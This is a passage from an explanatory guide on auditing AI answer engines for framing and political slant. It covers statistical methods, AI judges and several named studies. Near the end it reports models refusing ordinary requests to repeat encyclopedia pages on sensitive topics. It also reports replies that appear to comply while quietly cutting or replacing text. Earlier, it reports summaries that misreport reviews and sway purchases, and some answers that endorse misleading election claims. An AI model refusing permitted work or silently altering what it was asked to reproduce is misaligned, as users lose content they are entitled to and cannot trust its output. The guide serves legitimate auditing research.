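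Dropping qualifications makes findings sound firmer, which favours whichever side of a debate relies on new or limited studies. An engine that treated every paper the same way could therefore still tilt its summaries consistently towards one side.

### Tone and position as shortcuts

Matching claims by hand is slow, so some researchers look for signs of change that a program can measure across thousands of texts. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) uses two such measures on summaries of 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews.

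For framing, an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, labels each source and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's:

φ = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

Here n is the number of summaries, and I equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

The other measure detects summaries that give too much weight to the start of a text. A program cuts the source into thirds and calculates how similar the summary is to each, with 1 as the maximum. If b is the similarity to the beginning and m the similarity to the middle, the score is the share of summaries for which b is larger by more than 0.05:

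ψ = (1/n) × Σ I(b > m + 0.05)

Across four models, 21.86 per cent of summaries changed the framing of the source text, and 5.94 per cent gave too much weight to its start. The models changed the framing in 21.9 to 26.2 per cent of news interview summaries. For reviews, the rate was about 15 per cent for three of the models and 34.5 per cent for Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Most changes were to or from neutral, and under 1 per cent of news summaries switched between positive and negative.

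Sentiment is a poor proxy for framing. Entman defines a frame as promoting a particular problem, cause, moral judgment or remedy, which a summary can do without changing the tone. The herbicide answer and the turf answer from the lawn example could both count as neutral. A change of tone can also be harmless. In the paper's example, a reviewer praises a tablet, lists its faults, says "I am returning the tablet" and plans to try another brand. The judge labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary, which ends with the return, negative. The summary reports the buyer's verdict correctly, so any mistake was in the label for the review.

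Labelling errors may explain much of the result for reviews. Alessa and colleagues checked the labels from their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against the star ratings of 500 reviews and found it was right 92 per cent of the time, as they reported in replies to peer reviewers. If the judge erred independently on 8 per cent of sources and 8 per cent of summaries, the two labels would differ about 15 per cent of the time even when the summary had changed nothing. The study found about that rate for three of the four models. Errors on a review and its own summary are probably not independent, so labelling errors should produce fewer differences than this, but the study doesn't show how many fewer.

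One peer reviewer also pointed out that summarising always involves choices about emphasis, and that without summaries by people nobody can tell whether 21.86 per cent is high. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had picked tasks that leave little room for editorial judgment, since a review summary should keep the buyer's opinion and all parts of an interview are equally valid. The editor handling the paper accepted this argument for reviews but not for interviews, because there would be no reason to summarise an interview if every part mattered equally.

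Another reviewer called the 0.05 threshold arbitrary, and Alessa and colleagues conceded it was a simple rule of thumb. Summaries resembled the beginnings of texts more than the middles, and the difference was statistically significant for every model, but it was small, at most 0.022 on average. Openings also often introduce the subject, so any good summary might resemble them more.

None of the 18 methods fixed both framing changes and the tendency to favour the beginning of a text, and the results cast further doubt on the position score. One method summarised each third of a text separately and gave all three about the same space. With Llama 3 8B on reviews, this raised the average similarity to the source from 0.843 to 0.910, but the share of summaries that seemed to favour the beginning also rose, from 7.0 to 15.1 per cent. Either the method failed unexpectedly or the score responds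 to something other than balance. Making negative words less likely cut framing changes from 14.5 to 13.6 per cent but raised the position score to 18.4 per cent. An instruction to be unbiased and cover the whole text raised the score to 22.9 per cent and left framing changes slightly more common, at 15.2 per cent.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and Phi-3 all date from 2024 or earlier, and three of the four are small enough to run on a single good computer. A later version of the paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), added two newer models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. The averages rose to 26.42 per cent for framing and 10.12 per cent for position. The rise came entirely from the two new models, which changed the label of more than 40 per cent of news interviews. So we shouldn't assume that newer models do better, though neither of these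 is close to the systems behind today's answer engines.

The later version also tested whether changed summaries affect people. According to UC San Diego's article *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 participants read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them and decided whether they would buy the product. Readers of the summaries said they would buy in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for readers of the originals. The article calls this 32 per cent more likely, but the gap is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60 per cent more likely. Participants were also willing to pay 4.5 per cent more.

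The researchers chose the most extreme cases, in which a neutral or negative review had become a positive summary. Only about 4 per cent of the review summaries from the four original models changed in this way, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. The experiment shows that a summary that misreports a review can change what people decide to buy. It doesn't show that AI summaries generally make people buy more, and it didn't test summaries like the herbicide one, in which every statement is true but the selection is lopsided.

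## Measuring framing and political slant in the wording

A summary can keep every important claim in its sources and still present them in a slanted way. An auditor can measure the tone of its wording, its stance (the side it favours) or its frame (the terms in which it presents the issue). Tone takes the least interpretation to measure and framing the most, and the three measures can produce different results for the same text.

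Suppose an answer engine describes the proposed 20 mph limit in four sentences.

| Sentence (invented) | Tone | Stance on the limit | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers killed two children on residential streets last year. | Negative | For | Health and safety |
| Many parents no longer let their children walk to school. | Negative | For | Quality of life |
| The police have too few officers to enforce a lower limit. | Negative | Against | Capacity and resources |
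| The signs would cost $400,000. | Neutral | Against | Economics |

A program that scores tone would rate this answer negative, and a careless auditor might conclude that the engine opposes the limit. Someone coding stance would rate it neutral, because each side gets two sentences. Someone coding frames would notice that the case for the limit is about children, the case against it is about practicalities, and the answer doesn't mention drivers' longer journeys. If the engine changed its opening to "A lower limit would protect children", that sentence's tone would become positive, but its stance and frame would stay the same.

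### Word choice and tone

The simplest method is to count loaded words. An auditor lists terms that each side prefers, such as "undocumented" and "illegal" for the same immigrants, and a program counts them across thousands of answers. Anyone can repeat the count and get the same result. But the count doesn't distinguish the engine's own words from quotations, and it ignores negation. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, point out that adding "not" to "we are supportive of AI in education" reverses the meaning without changing any other word.

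Sentiment analysis scores how positive or negative a whole text sounds. Li and Sinnamon (2024) used it in an early audit of AI search, *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge*. In June 2023 they put 48 real searches to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity every day for a week, and collected 1,008 answers on climate change, vaccination, alternative energy and trust in the media. A program scored each question and answer from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The search "why alternative energy is bad" scored −0.75, and "renewable energy is important" scored 0.84. The correlation between question and answer scores was .46, so the tone of the questions accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the tone of the answers.

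Part of that link may have nothing to do with slant. An accurate answer to "will climate change kill us" has to mention deaths, so it will sound as gloomy as the question. The subject also affects the score. The median was −0.33 for answers on climate change and −0.39 for trust in the media, but 0.25 for vaccination and 0.24 for alternative energy. Li and Sinnamon note that the two negative subjects are problems and the two positive ones are solutions. The 1,008 answers also came from only 48 questions, so they are weaker evidence than 1,008 independent answers would be. Hu and colleagues, who held topic and question type constant, found no such link in AI Overviews.

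### Stance towards a proposal

*Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020), a manual for coding political texts, includes a simple test of stance. The coder imagines a staunch supporter and opponent of a policy and asks which of them would be pleased to see the article. The article counts as neutral if it is balanced or the coder can't decide. The test also works on texts that express no opinion. "Taxes on tobacco sales are expected to bolster the state's economy" sounds positive, but the codebook classes it as implicitly against smoking because it helps the case for taxing tobacco.

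The test records which side a statement helps, whether or not the statement is true. Under the codebook's rules, saying that humans cause climate change counts as support for climate legislation. An engine that reported the scientific consensus would therefore appear to take a side, so an auditor also needs an evidence-based baseline before calling the result slanted.

Li and Sinnamon hand-coded the stance of the 672 answers from Bing Chat and Perplexity. About 81 per cent of each system's answers supported the viewpoint in the question. Another 10 to 12 per cent opposed it, mainly when the question contradicted the facts, as in "climate change is not caused by humans". Many of the supportive answers were harmless, since an engine should list the benefits of vaccination when someone asks for them. But Perplexity answered "vaccination pros and cons" partly by reporting that experts who oppose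 immunisation find vaccines harmful.

A second person coded a tenth of these answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), rose from 0.59 to 0.71 after the coders clarified their instructions. The systems have changed a lot since 2023. Bing Chat is now Copilot. The audited version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and cited no sources, while today's ChatGPT can search the web for users and retain information about them.

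### Coding frames with a codebook

The *Policy Frames Codebook* has 14 general categories, including economics, security and defence, morality and ethics, and fairness and equality, plus "other" for anything that doesn't fit. The categories aren't tied to any one issue, so an auditor can apply them to texts about speed limits or immigration. A coder marks each passage that signals a category, and one sentence can have several. The coder then picks a primary frame for the whole text, the one readers are most likely to remember. The codebook includes rules for borderline cases. For instance, a shortage of border officers is coded as capacity and resources, while a shortage of money is also coded as economics.

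Framing differs from stance because people on opposite sides of an issue can also disagree about how to frame it. *The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) notes that both supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage may try to control whether people see it mainly as a matter of politics, law or ethics. An answer engine that always discussed it as a legal question would shape the debate even if no sentence favoured either side.

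Human coders often disagree about frames. For the Media Frames Corpus, 19 students coded thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Two of them agreed on every economic passage in a Denver Post editorial on immigration. But one coded its opening paragraph, about critics who want tighter immigration policies, as policy, and the other as public opinion.

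When the students marked the exact text that signalled a frame, their average agreement was only slightly better than chance, between 0.08 and 0.23 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha. Card and colleagues consider that measure too harsh because the instructions said little about where a passage should begin and end. Agreement on the primary frame of immigration articles was significantly higher in a later stage, when coders had clearer instructions and more feedback. Card and colleagues regard much of the remaining disagreement as useful information about how differently audiences can read the same text.

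### How well models identify frames

Raw agreement between two coders can mislead when a label is rare. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 100 answers as slanted, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If each had picked ten answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

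κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Researchers generally consider a score above 0.6 reasonably reliable.

Kunjar and colleagues compared models with human coders on American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic. Two of the researchers defined seven frames, such as public health failure and racial disparities, and checked 100 articles for each. Their agreement averaged a κ of 0.57 at first and 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements. The researchers used one coder's final labels as the standard for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.0 had a κ of 0.63, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B 0.52 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.46. BERT, an older type of language model, matched more of the labels than Llama (85 per cent against 81) but had a lower κ, 0.41.

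A program that only counted words scored 0.28, although it had scored 0.90 on the easier task of deciding whether an article was mainly about mpox. Claude's scores ranged from 0.95 for racial disparities to 0.42 for epidemic preparedness, a frame that the human coders had also disagreed about in the first round.

Newer models have done better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three human coders (the researchers themselves) apply the same written instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political-science studies. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the humans scored only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with one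 another about three times as much on texts that divided the humans, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were ambiguous.

The two studies are compatible. Nakamura and colleagues' coders, like Kunjar and colleagues' coders in the first round, did not train together or discuss difficult cases, and Claude also matched that first-round score. Better instructions may help models as discussion helps people. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Kunjar and colleagues had tried extra training and human feedback with little success, but mainly on the small Llama model.

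Some concepts may be too vague for people or models to code. Nakamura and colleagues' coders had an agreement score of 0.87 on whether a text contained negative campaigning, but −0.02 on whether its rhetoric was emotive, which is no better than chance. Before asking a model to rate how emotive an answer is, an auditor should check that people can agree on the ratings.

### Using AI judges

An AI judge makes it practical to code every answer in a large audit. Its rating prompt, like a codebook, defines the concept, sets the scale and gives rules for borderline cases. For the 20 mph answers, a prompt might ask whether a staunch supporter or opponent of the limit would prefer the text, on a scale from −3 to +3, and specify that an unexplained cost counts as slant against the limit. Nakamura and colleagues found that explicit rules like this improved agreement with people more than techniques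 such as giving the model a role.

The auditor should also choose the categories. Kunjar and colleagues had a model draw up its own list of frames, and its 11 frames matched only five of the seven that people had found. Even where frames on the two lists looked alike, the same model assigned different labels depending on which list it used.

Blinding means hiding from the judge anything that could sway its rating, such as the name of the engine or the result the auditor expects. The judges in the Princeton field audit, for example, were not told which answers had used ChatGPT's memory. Blinding may fail if a judge recognises the style of its maker's own products, which is one reason to use judges from two companies. When the two judges disagree, people can read the answer themselves.

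Using two judges doesn't protect against a lean they share. If both treat "undocumented" as neutral and "illegal" as loaded, they will agree on a neutral score for a text that uses the left's vocabulary. This is a realistic risk, since all six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned towards the Democrats. High agreement with people doesn't remove the risk either, because the people may have the same lean, or a judge's few errors may all favour one side. Nakamura and colleagues' agreement scores don't show which side the disagreements favoured.

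An auditor can test a judge for political lean by swapping the parties and their arguments in an answer, so that the text favours the other side equally. An unbiased judge would give the two versions equal and opposite scores. Suppose a judge gives the original −2 and the swapped version +1. If its lean shifts both scores by the same amount, that lean is their average, −0.5, and the original's real score is −1.5. Few political texts have an exact mirror image, so it is also worth having people from both parties code a sample by hand and using their labels to correct the overall estimate.

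### What a pair of questions can prove

Paired questions that differ only in the side they take can test whether an engine treats both sides alike. For example, Li and Sinnamon searched for "why vaccine mandates are unethical", which an auditor could pair with "why vaccine mandates are ethical". Their searches "renewable energy is important" and "why alternative energy is bad" would make a poor pair, because one is a statement, the other is a request for reasons, and they use different terms for the subject.

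Suppose the auditor asks each of the vaccine questions ten times. The engine adds a rebuttal to eight of its answers about why mandates are unethical, but to only two about why they are ethical. If it were equally likely to rebut either view, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about one time in 40. The engine probably gives people who doubt mandates more opposition than people who support them.

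The gap doesn't prove that the engine is wrong to rebut one side more often, because the other side may have better arguments. It also doesn't show which set of answers needs to change, since the engine could close the gap by adding rebuttals to one set or removing them from the other. One topic can't establish a political lean, because the same engine might rebut the left more often on nuclear power.

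A single answer to each question would be even weaker evidence. When asked the real question, Bing Chat sometimes called mandates controversial and sometimes stated clearly that they are ethical. An auditor who asked each question only once might have found a large gap or almost none.

### Two audits of election answers

*Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* measured the visibility of parties and issues rather than wording. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, the researchers asked four search engines and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Copilot, neutral questions such as who to vote for. They counted the parties and issues mentioned in 4,358 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers, then compared the counts with polls, past results and press coverage.

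In the five EU countries studied, the radical right's share of political mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points above its share in the polls and 17 points above its share of press coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls and past election results would predict, but not more than the press did. It mentioned the Greens more than most of the baselines would predict. In the United States, 83 per cent of Google's issue results concerned topics that mattered more to Republicans, or 62 per cent with the economy excluded. ChatGPT mentioned issues roughly in proportion to their importance to voters.

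Counting mentions doesn't measure stance, so a headline warning against a radical-right party counts the same as one praising it. The researchers acknowledge this but cite evidence that visibility affects votes regardless of tone. Their chatbot results are also much less certain than their search engine results. The chatbot results come from 128 answers about the European elections and 77 about the American one, and ChatGPT answered without web access.

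De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested much newer systems in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). In June 2026 they asked six models, with web search switched on, 20 questions about each of ten US states in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary ones about voting and five were leading questions based on disputed or misleading claims about subjects such as voting by noncitizens and the security of ballot drop boxes.

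On the ordinary questions, 71 per cent of the English answers and 55 per cent of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete. In English, the rate ranged from 61 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark to 89 per cent for GPT-5.5. On the leading questions, the models rejected the claim in 91 per cent of English answers and 89 per cent of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 11 of 600 answers. Muse Spark and Gemini 3.5 Flash hedged most often, in 22 and 18 per cent of their English answers. The models did best on well-known fraud claims that journalists had already checked. Only Grok 4.3 rejected a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

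De la Fuente and colleagues also recorded whether an answer acknowledged the concern behind a question, such as the wish for secure elections, while rejecting the claim. None of the models did this consistently. An answer that corrects the error may still make the reader feel foolish for asking, and an accuracy score would not measure this.

These results are weak evidence about political slant. The leading questions often concerned claims that circulate mainly on the American right, and the study had no matching set from the left. A model that rejected false claims from the right but accepted those from the left could therefore have done well. An AI judge coded the answers to these questions. Analysts checked a 5 per cent sample, or about 30 answers, and estimated that the judge was 92 to 100 per cent accurate. The researchers asked each question only once and used the developer interface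 for five of the six models. They chose states with disputed or recently changed rules, where errors were more likely.

### Question wording and forced choices

A common objection to audits of political slant is that the questions create the slant they measure. Loaded wording can produce a slanted answer, and a questionnaire can force a model to choose one position when it would normally describe several.

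The objection has some merit. The researchers who studied the 2024 elections did not find the left-wing lean that many questionnaire studies report, and they think this is probably because they asked neutral, open questions. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models given multiple-choice questions tended to infer that a researcher was asking, which may have affected their answers. In the Princeton audit, people's own ChatGPT accounts answered in free text and very rarely recommended outright how to vote. A test that required a choice would have produced far more recommendations than voters receive.

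But open-ended answers can also lean. The free-text answers in Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study leaned towards libertarian and left-wing arguments. The direction of a measured slant depends partly on what the auditor counts, because an engine can mention the radical right often and still give more space to left-wing arguments. These studies used different models, years and subjects, so they can't show how much difference the question format makes. To find out, an auditor would have to ask the same engines about the same issues in both formats at about the same time.

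People ask loaded questions, so if an engine answers them differently from neutral ones, that sensitivity to wording is a property of the engine that readers also encounter. It becomes an audit error only when the auditor reports the result of one wording as the engine's general position. Forced-choice questions are a weaker measure of what people read, because most users never give an engine a list of options, but they can still reveal a preference that qualifications obscure in free text.

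## Telling a systematic pattern from chance across millions of answers

An auditor who finds that an engine's answers lean one way still has to show that the lean is systematic, meaning that it is large enough to matter and persists when the auditor rewords the questions, repeats them, asks them on other days and moves to other topics. Even a million answers may not be enough to show this, because luck averages out only if each answer adds new information, and most answers in a large audit add little.

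### How a million answers can be worth five thousand

Suppose an auditor scores a million answers for political lean, and the scores have a mean of 0.01 towards the right and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error, the typical distance between a sample's mean and the true mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, or 0.001. The mean is ten standard errors from zero (z = 10), which would almost never happen by chance.

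Now suppose that the million answers came from 1,000 questions, each asked 1,000 times. Answers to the same question resemble one another. The within-question correlation, ρ, measures how much, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different questions) to 1 (identical). With n answers in total and m answers per question, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

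If ρ is 0.2, the million answers are equivalent to about 5,000 independent answers (1,000,000 ÷ 200.8). The standard error rises to 0.014 and z falls to 0.7. Chance alone would produce a mean at least this far from zero about half the time.

More repeats would hardly help, because with this correlation, answers to 1,000 questions can never give more information than 5,000 independent answers. Ten answers per question would give as much as about 3,600. Adding new questions would help much more. Asking 11,200 questions ten times each would take only 112,000 answers, and a mean of 0.01 would then be two standard errors from zero.

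The smaller sample applies when the auditor generalizes beyond the questions asked. If the auditor cares only about those 1,000 questions, the repeated answers measure the lean on them precisely, and that lean is real. But people usually want to know how an engine treats politics in general.

Answers also cluster. For example, ten questions about abortion share a topic, and answers collected on one day share the same news and probably the same model version. To allow for this, a program can draw whole topics at random, recalculate the mean, and repeat this thousands of times to measure how much the mean varies.

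The clustered result has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.02 to 0.04, so any average lean is probably less than half the shift of 0.10 that the Princeton field audit found when ChatGPT's memory was on. An auditor who had decided beforehand that leans below 0.05 were too small to matter could report that the engine has no meaningful average lean. But a lean of 0.3 to the right on immigration and 0.3 to the left on health care could cancel out in the average, so the auditor also has to test each topic.

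### Fifty false alarms in a thousand tests

A test at the 5 per cent level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when there is nothing to find, so an auditor who tests a fair engine on 1,000 topics will find about 50 "significant" slants. If the engine is instead slanted on 100 of the topics and the test catches 80 of them, it will also flag about 45 of the 900 fair ones, so more than a third of the reported slants will be false.

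The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, a result then needs a p-value below 0.00005, so the auditor will miss many real slants. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported results. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit, which is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 5 per cent. The auditor then finds the largest p-value within its limit and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values.

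| Rank | Topic (invented) | p-value | Limit | Reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immigration | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | Guns | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | Abortion | 0.016 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | Climate | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | Policing | 0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | Housing | 0.045 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | Trade | 0.200 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | Health care | 0.410 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | Education | 0.630 | 0.045 | No |
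| 10 | Farming | 0.880 | 0.050 | No |

Without a correction for multiple comparisons, the auditor would report six slants. Bonferroni would keep two of them, and Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four. Abortion is one of the four even though its p-value is above its own limit, because climate has a larger p-value and is within its limit.

The 5 per cent is an average over many audits, so a single audit can exceed it. The guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, and it covers only the tests the auditor includes in the correction. An auditor who tries every combination of five engines, three judges and four wordings has run 60 tests on each topic, and reporting only the most striking one makes the correction invalid.

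### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Collecting more answers reduces chance variation but does nothing about an AI judge that makes mistakes. Suppose a judge flags 12 per cent of answers as slanted. A hand-coded sample shows that it catches 80 per cent of the slanted answers (its sensitivity is 0.80) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the fair ones. The flagged answers are a mixture of both:

0.12 = true rate × 0.80 + (1 − true rate) × 0.05

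Solving this gives a true rate of (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9.3 per cent. Out of every 100 answers, the judge correctly flags about 7.5, misses about 2 and wrongly flags about 4.5, so more than a third of the answers it flags are fair.

The corrected figure depends heavily on the hand-coded sample. If people coded 200 fair answers and the judge flagged ten of them, its false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent. The true rate of slant would then be between about 6 and 13 per cent, no matter how many millions of answers the judge had labelled.

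A judge's error rates can also differ between the groups being compared. Suppose that 9.3 per cent of answers are slanted, whether the questions come from the left or the right, and that the judge catches 80 per cent of the slanted answers in both groups. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of fair answers to questions from the left and 8 per cent of fair answers to questions from the right, it will flag 12.0 per cent of all answers on the left and 14.7 per cent on the right. With enough answers, that false difference will be highly statistically significant. The auditor therefore has to measure the judge's errors separately for each group.

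Two newer methods build the correction into the analysis, using a random sample of the audit's own answers that people have coded by hand. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and AI labels in the sample. If people flag 9.3 per cent of 500 answers and the judge flags 12 per cent of the same 500, the auditor subtracts 2.7 points from the judge's overall rate. The resulting margin of error is valid even if the judge is inaccurate. With the error rates above, it would be about 2.2 points either way, compared with 2.6 from the 500 hand-coded answers alone, so a mediocre judge adds only a little precision even when it labels a million answers.

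Design-based supervised learning corrects the labels answer by answer, so the auditor can use them in a regression, for instance to test whether slant depends on the topic or the user's party. The auditor can also hand-code rare or difficult answers more often, after setting and recording each answer's chance of selection. If an answer had a one-in-ten chance of selection, any disagreement between the person and the judge counts ten times. Neither method can correct the human coders' own lean.

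### The MIT study of the 2024 election

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) shows how these problems arise in practice. The researchers questioned 12 models about the US presidential election almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024, and MIT CSAIL puts the number of answers at 16 million. All 12 models came out before July 2024 and newer ones have long since overtaken them, so the study's findings about particular models are now historical.

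The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each one in 22 forms. One form was the plain question, while others put a statement such as "I am a Democrat" in front of it or added an instruction such as "Explain your reasoning". To the resulting 12,606 questions, they added 32 on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. Eight of the models had no web access, but the researchers also tested three of these with Google Search connected. Perplexity's model could search the web. The work cost about $45,000, and OpenAI and Google covered a quarter of that with credits.

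The design separates changes in the models from changes in the world. Campaign news should not affect the answers to 158 of the questions, such as one about the debate over health care before 2024, so if those answers shift, the model itself has probably changed. The answers to the other 415 could reasonably change, such as those about which candidate voters trust on the economy. The 32 questions unrelated to elections help show whether a change reached beyond that topic.

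To compare answers on such different subjects, the researchers used a program to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated how far each day's answer was from the average answer to the same question over the whole period. This measure detects almost any change, including in style, but it can't show whether an answer moved left or right.

Several models' answers changed abruptly on 3 and 24 September, and GPT-4o's did so on 2 October. The October change coincided with an OpenAI update to the model, but Cen and colleagues could not explain the September changes, which were mostly small. On 23 September, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that its forecast for Kamala Harris "still reflects a net unfavorable rating", and a day later that it reflected "the challenges she faces in public perception". The next day, the same model, which had previously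 only declined to predict the vote by income, began to add that lower-income voters may lean Democratic.

The change on 3 September affected models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so an update by either company is unlikely to explain it. The study also moved to a newer Perplexity model on that date. If the researchers edited anything else in their program or its prompts at the same time, the edit could have changed the answers from several companies' models at once. An auditor should rule out changes in the audit before looking for changes in the models.

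The study's own design probably caused one of the changes it found. To save money, the researchers cut off every answer after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Answers from the version of GPT-4o with web search changed abruptly in mid-October, when more of them were being cut off before they reached the point. The cut-offs also made some answers look more alike than they were, because many began by restating the question.

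The models also varied from day to day for no obvious reason. The researchers had set the eight offline models to choose the most likely wording every time, which should have made the answers repeat exactly. Gemini 1.0 Pro still varied noticeably, and Claude 3 Haiku varied much less. Any rule for detecting change therefore has to use each model's normal variation.

Sixteen million answers also provide far less evidence than 16 million independent answers would. Cen and colleagues note that the daily samples were highly correlated and sometimes identical, and that the bands on their charts show the spread of the data, not confidence intervals. If the within-question correlation were 0.2, as in the invented example, 573 questions would be equivalent to at most about 2,900 independent answers, however often each was asked. The true number might be lower, because many of the questions differ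 only in the candidate or state they name.

#### What happened when users stated who they were

Every model's answers changed when the question mentioned the user's identity. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning, answers to two different identities differed by about 0.08 on average. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive and GPT-4 generally the least. GPT-4o was most sensitive to political party. Its answers to people who said they were white were the closest to those it gave when the user mentioned no identity.

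The content often stayed similar while the emphasis changed. On 11 August, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the health care debate before 2024. For a self-described Democrat, it began with Democrats' support for wider access and affordability. For a Republican, it listed Republican priorities, such as less government involvement and more consumer choice, and proposals like health savings accounts. For someone who identified as neither a man nor a woman, the list of disputes included women's reproductive rights, which the other two answers did not mention.

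Some of this variation is noise. The researchers used questions about the election process as a rough baseline, because the date of an election doesn't depend on who is asking. Most models' answers varied more than this baseline on questions about the candidates and questions that called for analysis. The Princeton audit measured noise more directly, by repeating identical questions under identical settings. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that few users state their identity in this way.

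#### Traits, forecasts and the choice of question

The researchers also asked the models which candidate best fit each of 27 descriptions, such as "trustworthy" and "divisive". The models linked Trump most strongly with words such as "divisive" and "corrupt", and Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". But for every trait, more than 40 per cent of the weight went to "other" or "unsure". After Harris's nomination on 5 August, Biden's scores fell on nearly every trait. The researchers were right to warn against treating the nomination as the cause, because most of the models had no web access and could not have read about it, and the period before it was only two weeks long.

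Many models refused to forecast the winner, so the researchers inferred a forecast from other answers. Suppose a model predicts that 60 per cent of Trump voters, 20 per cent of Harris voters and 44 per cent of all voters will call crime the most important issue. Those figures are consistent only if Trump has 60 per cent of the vote, because 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44.

GPT-4o's answers about education, immigration and climate change implied that Harris would win, while its answers about the federal government implied that Trump would. For some questions, no combination of the candidates' voters could produce the model's figure for all voters. The differences between subjects are a real example of the clustering problem. An auditor who had asked about only one subject, even thousands of times, would have reported a firm forecast that answers on another subject contradicted.

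### Two monitors that kept asking

Because answers change and disappear, Metaxa and Engler argue for longitudinal monitoring, which means asking the same questions at regular intervals and keeping the answers. Metaxa helped build one such monitor, AI Watchman, and some of the MIT researchers later built another.

The MIT monitor is the LLM Election Observatory, a public dashboard led by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III. Every few days, the team asks several chatbots a fixed set of questions, varying the user's stated location, party and identity (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*, MIT News). The questions cover subjects including election certification, contested issues and forecasts of the results. The dashboard also tracks where chatbots get their information (MIT News, *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms*). One question, about the debate over tech regulation "prior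 to 2026", follows a template from the 2024 study, which should make it easier to compare the two elections.

In September the Observatory's leaders said it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy, and that they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously, according to Tiffany Hsu's article in the New York Times. Their caution is reasonable, because repeated questions can yield little independent information.

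The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton cites the Observatory as an example of audits that do not reflect how people use chatbots, because such audits typically use developer interfaces and miss personalisation. Cen and colleagues considered using the chatbots themselves in 2024, but usage limits were too strict for 12,000 questions, and they would have needed new accounts every day to stop one day's questions from influencing the next day's answers. Asking a fixed set of questions for months can show when a model changed, while the Princeton method can show what voters saw on four days.

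AI Watchman tracks refusals by language models over time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues describe the system in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They chose 421 topics in 52 categories, mostly from the Pew Research Center's research subjects, and collected 3,121 related Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks, the system prompts models to repeat each page word for word and records whether they refuse. The researchers froze the page text so that later Wikipedia edits can't change the results.

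In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent, which is consistent with OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. DeepSeek refused about 31 per cent of pages on topics sensitive in China, such as censorship and the persecution of Uyghurs, while GPT-5 refused 0.4 per cent. These models are no longer the latest.

Few people ask a model to repeat an encyclopedia article, so counting refusals to do so is an unusual test. It can show that a subject has become difficult for a model to discuss, but it doesn't measure how the model frames the subject when it does answer. The count also excludes replies that appear to comply but cut or replace part of the text. Dai and colleagues found such replies increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5, so refusals may have fallen partly because models now avoid subjects in a different way.

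### Detecting a sudden change

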